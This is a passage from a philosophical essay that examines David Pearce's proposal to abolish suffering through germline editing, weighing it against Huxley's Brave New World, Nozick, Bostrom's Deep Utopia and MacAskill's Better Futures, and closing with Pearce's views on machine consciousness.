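No clinic can yet offer parents the choice Pearce describes. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* (2026) reports on experiments that a team led by Dieter Egli published in September 2026. The team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They edited three genes, one involved in cholesterol and two in haemoglobin, and followed the embryos for six or seven days. In some experiments every cell carried the intended change, but in others the editing left different cells with different genomes or deleted large pieces of chromosome. These deletions were less frequent than with the older CRISPR method. Egli concludes that the technique is not currently safe to use for having children.

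Editing mood is a much bigger task. In his social media posts, Pearce (2026) lists "a dozen or so genes" that might make unpleasant experience trivial. He grants that many genes affect each trait, that each gene affects many traits, and that upbringing and surroundings change the outcome.

Private investment in embryo editing is advancing faster than public regulation. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos for thousands of disorders, will support the next stage of Egli's work. The US government does not fund research on human embryos. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes another company, Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that correcting disease genes in embryos is worth the risk. In June, Nature Asia (2026) summarised a base-editing study by a second group of researchers, who want broad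 public debate and support before any clinical use.

American scientists have so far relied on an informal understanding not to edit embryos. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* (2026), the biochemist Alexis Komor says that Egli's team may have broken it, and calls the work a gateway to enhancement. Egli replies that the toxicity he found rules out editing without a medical need. That reply would no longer apply if the safety problems were solved, and companies that sell to parents would then have the most influence over what came next. That outcome fits McCormick's fears about access better than Huxley's all-powerful state.

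### What happens to people who refuse?

Pearce doesn't expect government to disappear. In *Brave New World?* he says that once people stop ageing, couples can't be left to decide for themselves how many children to have, because the Earth would soon run out of room. Any society that ended ageing would face this problem, whether or not it had also engineered happiness. But a government that licensed births could easily attach conditions to the licence, and gene editing would be an obvious one.

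Pearce also expects voters to examine political candidates' DNA as closely as their sex lives, since it would be "imprudent to elect unenriched primitives". This would exclude people from office because of a choice their parents made, which is uncomfortably close to the castes he criticises in Huxley. He thinks the transition will need safeguards as elaborate as those around nuclear launch codes. And if most people eventually live in virtual worlds, whoever runs the machines will have power over all of them. Pearce asks who would run the machines and who would oversee them, then says the subject deserves many books.

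Pearce went further in his remarks to Joy, saying that suffering will probably last for centuries more, partly because "unless all prospective parents worldwide submit to germ-line editing", unedited genomes will persist and spread. He imagined that the world's last unpleasant experience might occur among ideological holdouts on a Reservation like the Savage's, though he called the scenario fanciful. When asked whether human minds had any place in the future, he said they did not, and that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired".

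Pearce also told Joy that once suffering has ended, "multiple genetic safeguards" should ensure that pain can never recur. These safeguards would prevent every later generation from reversing the decision, even if it discovered a good reason to do so. They also go against his 2011 advice to do nothing irrevocable until people understand the consequences. Some bioethicists now favour reversible changes instead. According to a news summary, *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that the prospect of undoing heritable edits weakens the case for banning them.

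Pearce would say that compulsion won't be necessary. He wrote in 2026 that it is important to stress freedom of choice, but he expects the phrase to sound as odd one day as "optional migraines" does now. He may be right about most people. No law makes patients accept an anaesthetic, and hardly anyone has surgery without one. But parents who refuse editing pass the risk to a child, unlike an adult who refuses an anaesthetic and feels the pain herself. With about 130 million births a year worldwide, about 1.3 million children a year would still be born able to suffer even if 99% of parents chose editing.

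Voluntary choice could therefore make suffering rare, but it could end suffering completely only if every parent in every generation agreed. Animals can't consent to the changes Pearce proposes for them. He hopes for global consent to remaking wild nature, "or at least acquiescence", but anyone who objected would still have to live with the result.

Pearce could keep the choice voluntary and accept that some suffering will remain. His ethics make this difficult, because a negative utilitarian considers the pain of children whose parents are the last few to refuse as urgent as anyone else's, and thinks the parents' liberty matters little in comparison. In 2026 he wrote, perhaps half joking, that ending suffering would take "Super-Machiavellian political guile". Supporters who came to the project because they care about people's preferences don't face this difficulty, since they could stop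 once every parent who wanted a happier child could have one.

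## Can a world without suffering still be a bad one, and what if AI shapes it?

Suppose Huxley's Controllers cured Bernard's discontent, stopped the electric shocks and made every Epsilon blissful, so that nobody in the World State ever had an unpleasant feeling again, but they kept the castes, the censorship and the ban on love. Many readers would find this world worse than the original, since nobody in it could feel that something was missing, but one of Pearce's arguments implies that nothing in it would be wrong.

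### Harms that nobody feels

In the "Things Go Wrong" section of HedWeb's *Brave New World?*, Pearce argues that our idea of something going wrong grew out of unpleasant experience and doesn't make sense without it. Among people biologically incapable of feeling bad, the idea would apply only in a stretched sense, much as a robot can register damage without minding it. He concludes that "ill-effects" from which no one ever suffers are "ontological flights of fancy", and that a happy dystopia is close to a contradiction in terms. But he raises the awkward case of an ideal theocracy whose God turns out not to exist, and leaves open whether it would be a real utopia.

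This works only if felt experience is the one thing that can make a life go well or badly, a view philosophers call hedonism. Suppose a man's wife and friends secretly despise him but pretend otherwise until he dies, and he never suffers from it. Most people would still say that his life went worse than he thought, even if they learned that his wife and friends enjoyed themselves. Pearce needs to explain why they are mistaken. The origin of the idea doesn't settle the matter, because ideas often apply beyond the experiences that gave rise to them. People may have learned about numbers by counting on their fingers, but some numbers are too large for anyone to count to.

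Elsewhere in the essay, Pearce writes that once suffering has gone, immoral acts become impossible "on any utilitarian analysis, at least". This claim is too strong even when limited to utilitarianism. Painlessly killing a happy hermit causes no suffering, but a classical utilitarian would count the happy years he lost, and only a negative utilitarian could find nothing wrong with the killing.

Pearce's verdict on the novel is also hard to reconcile with his argument. He calls Huxley's citizens "manipulated dupes" while granting that they are typically happy. He says we dislike manipulation because we associate it with frustration and depression, but then our dislike would be a kind of mistake when the dupes feel fine. He can still say that the World State falls short of the richer happiness it might have had. But that would mean a society can be much worse than it should be without anyone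 in it suffering, which is most of what people mean by a happy dystopia.

### The experience machine

The best-known case against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give its users any experience they wanted. A woman inside it might believe she was writing a great novel when she was really floating in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and he took this to show that we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Some of the reluctance may be ordinary distrust of a strange machine, so the example doesn't refute hedonism, but hedonists still have to explain the reluctance.

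Pearce responds in BLTC's *Superhappiness*, a list of ten objections to radical mood enrichment and his replies. He says recalibration is a different technology. People with a higher set-point could engage with the world and each other as closely as before, perhaps more so, since today's happiest people tend to have the fullest social lives and depressed people tend to withdraw. He then calls this reply simplistic, because for many things there is no fact outside the mind that an experience machine could misrepresent.

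Pearce's first reply is a reasonable prediction about how recalibrated people would live. But if experience were all that mattered, nobody would need reassuring that they would stay in touch with reality, so he is appealing to a value that his argument about happy dystopias leaves out. His second point fits that argument better, but it covers only some cases. It may apply to whether a joke is funny, since there may be no fact about that apart from people's reactions, but it doesn't apply to whether the man's wife loves him, because there is a fact about that.

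### False happiness, grief and love

Pearce's answer to the charge that engineered happiness is false has the same weakness. He points out that natural selection shaped our moods to spread genes, so a feeling isn't more authentic just because it is natural. Engineered happiness could feel more real than ordinary life does now, and he thinks authenticity should be "a design-specification of conscious mind". He is right that natural feelings can mislead. But critics who call a happiness false usually mean that it is based on something untrue, and a stronger sense of reality wouldn't change that. Pearce himself notes that our sense of reality can vary while reality does not.

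He also asks why happiness should need a justification any more than the colour green or the taste of peppermint does. This is a better reply, at least for moods. A woman who wakes up cheerful for no reason isn't making a mistake, but delight at the news of a friend's death could be mistaken, because it is about something.

Pearce recognizes that this is a serious objection. He imagines a friend who says he might be sad if you died but wouldn't let it spoil his whole day, and admits that such a person would seem "not much of a friend at all". In the novel, children eat sweets while they watch people die. Pearce responds by repeating his claim that engineering could make people kinder, but this addresses how people would behave, not how they would feel about a friend's death.

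Recalibration does allow a fuller answer. A bereaved person would feel worse than before, so her mood would at least change in the right direction, unlike the children's. She could also sit with the dying, keep her promises to them and remember them. Most people wouldn't want their death to cause someone they love years of misery, but they would probably want it to cause more than a slight dip. In his posts for HedWeb (2026), Pearce compares life above hedonic zero to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasurable throughout. It is hard to imagine a dip of that kind as grief.

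Pearce has an easier case on love, since Huxley's citizens are loveless because the Controllers forbid it and condition people against it. Natural love is often fickle and depends heavily on looks. Pearce thinks genetic changes could make it deeper and more lasting, and that a happier John and Lenina could have stayed together for good. He also suggests that everyone could be in love with everyone else, if they chose. That sounds kinder than Huxley's slogan "Everyone belongs to everyone else", but it raises a similar worry, since people value being loved partly because somebody singled them out.

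### Beauty on demand

Pearce thinks the greatness of art depends partly on its audience. He says we admire tragedies about murder and despair because our own lives contain so much misery. Happier people might let the classics fall into obscurity, and their own art would look vapid to us. In BLTC's *Superhappiness*, he proposes finding the brain's signature of aesthetic experience and amplifying it directly, to produce experiences "billions of times more beautiful" than any today.

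His example of humour suggests what could go wrong. Stimulating one region of the left temporal cortex makes everything seem hilarious, and nobody would call that a good sense of humour. Pearce agrees, and wants people to keep telling better from worse rather than feel an "undiscriminating cosmic 'wow'". But if the beauty lies entirely in the response, it is hard to say what would make their judgements correct.

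None of these losses is a reason to leave animals in pain. As Pearce says, nobody thinks a gazelle's suffering is necessary for great literature. He wants contraception to replace predation in wildlife parks, and would reprogramme carnivores or phase them out. People may object for other reasons, such as the value of wild nature, but the complaint about shallow happiness hardly applies. This is one of his strongest points, because he thinks most of the world's suffering is not human.

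### Judging from a darkened mind

Pearce's more sweeping defence is that brains like ours corrupt whatever they try to imagine, so if a blissful future strikes us as a nightmare, that reflects our own gloom and is no evidence about the future. McCormick asked in reply, "How were you able to transcend your own genetically/chemically darkened mind?" If our distaste for engineered bliss is worthless as evidence, Pearce's enthusiasm for it should be worthless too.

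Pearce can explain how we know that suffering is bad. In the interview with Joy, he called agony and despair "self-intimatingly bad", meaning that anyone who feels them knows directly that they are bad, and a person doesn't need an enhanced brain for that. But this leaves open whether anything else is bad. Blissful people wouldn't necessarily be better judges of that, because by Pearce's own account feeling good can distort judgement. He told Joy that pleasure is "insidiously morally corrupting", because it persuades people to accept a world full of pain and have children in it.

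For a related reason, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2012) doubts in *Reinventing Cockaigne* that anyone can know what such a future would be like. Cockaigne was a medieval fantasy land with walls made of sausages. Hauskeller describes Pearce as Bostrom's "comrade-in-arms" and quotes Pearce's promise of "sublime and all-pervasive happiness", but he doesn't discuss *Brave New World* or argue that bliss would be empty. He thinks transhumanists' glowing descriptions hide how little they know, and work less like forecasts than like promises that accompany a command. In his view, a brighter imagined future makes the present look duller and makes the risks easier to dismiss.

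This is a fair criticism of much of Pearce's prose. He says both that future bliss is beyond our comprehension and that we will love it. The criticism is weaker against the case for ending pain, since someone with kidney stones can want them gone without imagining a paradise. Hauskeller grants that utopian dreams have driven progress, and Pearce himself separates the urgent work of ending suffering from what he calls "speculative flights of fantasy".

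### When nobody needs to work

Pearce dismisses the World State's refusal to automate menial work, saying of the drudgery "that's what robots are for". But the Controllers were right to worry that people can be left without a role, and AI could put everyone in that position.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, starts by supposing that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. In the resulting "solved world", no practical task needs human effort and people can change their own nature as they like. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with older, "shallow" utopias, which still have scarcity and illness but handle them better. The *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls the difficulty posed by a solved world an "existentialist threat", in contrast to the existential threat that Bostrom examined in his earlier book *Superintelligence*.

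Talking to Greenberg (2024), in *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. People have to pay the rent and brush their teeth, and many take pride in supporting a family. He asked whether we would become "contented pleasure blobs" without such needs, and then listed what a good life could still contain:

- **Pleasure.** Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too quickly, and that it might turn out to be the most important single thing.
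- **Experience texture.** People could take their pleasure in something, such as beauty or the understanding of a truth.
- **Artificial purpose.** A golfer adopts a pointless goal and a rule against carrying the ball to the hole. People could likewise set themselves goals that ruled out help from AI.
- **Purposes that come from other people.** If a friend wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. Some traditions also survive only if people keep them up in person.
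- **Quiet values.** Honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape may matter more once emergencies are over, as stars become visible after sunset.

Readers of *Brave New World*, where citizens fill their time with Obstacle Golf, may find artificial purpose shallow. Purposes that come from other people are more promising, because nobody has to pretend they matter. Bostrom admits that his simplest version of this idea, in which two people adopt preferences for each other's sake, is "a bit hokey".

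Pearce also promises "a hugely greater sense of purpose", which he expects from better dopamine function, whereas Bostrom wants people to have actual reasons for what they do. The difference is clearest in Bostrom's discussion of parenthood with Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. He imagined a robot secretly replacing a parent so perfectly that nobody ever noticed. For anyone who cares about truth in relationships, he said, the swap "might already be a disvalue". If so, it would be a harm from which nobody suffers, which Pearce says cannot exist.

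Bostrom doesn't present this as an answer to Pearce, with whom he founded the World Transhumanist Association. He explained the book's main ideas to Greenberg without mentioning Pearce, and referred to *Brave New World* only as a well-known dystopia. The reviewer Smith thinks the book builds on Huxley's *Island*, but Bostrom doesn't make that comparison himself.

Bostrom and Pearce still agree about a good deal. Bostrom told Greenberg that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a solved world. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom, much as Pearce might, mocks the preservation of nature by imagining visiting aliens who insist on protecting Earth's predators, including psychopaths.

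### Pleasant futures that miss most of the value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how good a future would be if it avoided every obvious disaster. The essay is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, about improving the futures in which humanity survives. They address the same question as Pearce but are not replying to him.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, with very little suffering among animals or digital beings. They compare it with the best future humanity could feasibly reach. If a coin toss between that best future and extinction would be better than having the common-sense utopia for certain, the utopia has less than half the value of the best future. They think this could easily be true.

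One reason is that people might be wrong about well-being. Suppose they fill the future with "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, that future would lack almost everything of value. But filling the future with rich human lives would be a mistake if only experience matters, since the same resources could have supported far more bliss. The inhabitants might not notice either error, because they could engineer themselves to be satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

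Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 out of 1. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the 0.03. On this model, a blissful society with almost no freedom would be worth very little. This result depends on the assumption that the factors multiply. If they add instead, the same society keeps most of its value.

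Some of their other points favour Pearce. A future society might ban its most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural, as most countries ban recreational drugs today, and a reflexive fear of *Brave New World* could produce such a ban. Under one way of weighing good against bad, a future stops being mostly great if even one part in ten billion trillion of its resources goes towards bad things. That standard is close to Pearce's demand that suffering end completely.

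In April 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced a week of discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the series' authors warned against treating a future as barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Our own world with all the pain removed might be such a future, and it would still be full of good things, so missing the chance for something better wouldn't make it a dystopia. Pearce could easily accept this. He told Joy that his kind of negative utilitarian uses happiness only to break ties between worlds with equal suffering, so a merely pleasant future would already have achieved what matters most.

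MacAskill's practical advice is harder to reconcile with Pearce's project. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill wants people to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can steer itself towards something better, rather than for one fixed ideal. A society on gradients of bliss could be a viatopia if its members could still change course, but Pearce's genetic safeguards against the return of pain would remove some of that choice.

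### Machines that cannot feel

In the May 2025 interview by Pearce and Joy, Pearce bases his view of AI on a theory of consciousness. He believes that only quantum effects in the brain can explain how about 86 billion neurons give a person a single, unified experience. Digital computers depend on those effects disappearing, so he concludes that no program running on one could feel anything, even if it copied a brain exactly. He admits that this is a minority view and proposes testing it with experiments on quantum interference in the nervous system. If he is wrong, he says, the abolitionist project "would be transformed".

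Pearce accepts that AI can be extraordinarily capable, but he worries that a machine with no feelings could not know that agony is bad. A superintelligent one might fill the world with "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) or "dolorium" (its painful opposite) without understanding either. Whether it did good or harm would depend on how people had programmed it.

Joy suggested that superintelligence might do in years what Pearce had expected to take centuries, but Pearce kept his estimate, mostly for social reasons. He cited parents who refuse gene editing, the scandal over the Chinese scientist He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, which has stalled reproductive engineering, and the continuing spread of factory farming. Faster science wouldn't remove these obstacles, though better persuasion might. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce predicts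 that AI will soon explain the abolitionist project better than any human. His website also carries an exchange in which Anthropic's model Claude agrees to write a 2026 update of the Huxley essay, with new material on gene editing and AI.

If Pearce is wrong that computers feel nothing, a society that believes him could let digital beings suffer on an enormous scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that such beings, if they come to exist in vast numbers, will greatly outnumber biological ones.

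If he is right, the danger is nearly the reverse, because people could end up leaving the world to machines that seem cheerful but feel nothing. Greenberg told Bostrom that talking to AIs would lose much of its meaning for him if they weren't conscious, and Bostrom replied that people might in time forget to ask whether they were. Nobody would suffer from leaving the world to such machines, so Pearce's argument about happy dystopias doesn't let him call it a mistake.

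The same goes for extinction. Pearce mentioned the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone soon, and remarked that this outcome would "elegantly align" with traditional negative utilitarianism. "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong," he added. He says he doesn't want to bring extinction about and wants a future of superhuman bliss. But a dead planet would also be free of suffering, so to explain why the blissful future would be much better, he has to count its happiness as valuable, even though nobody on a dead planet would be there to miss it.
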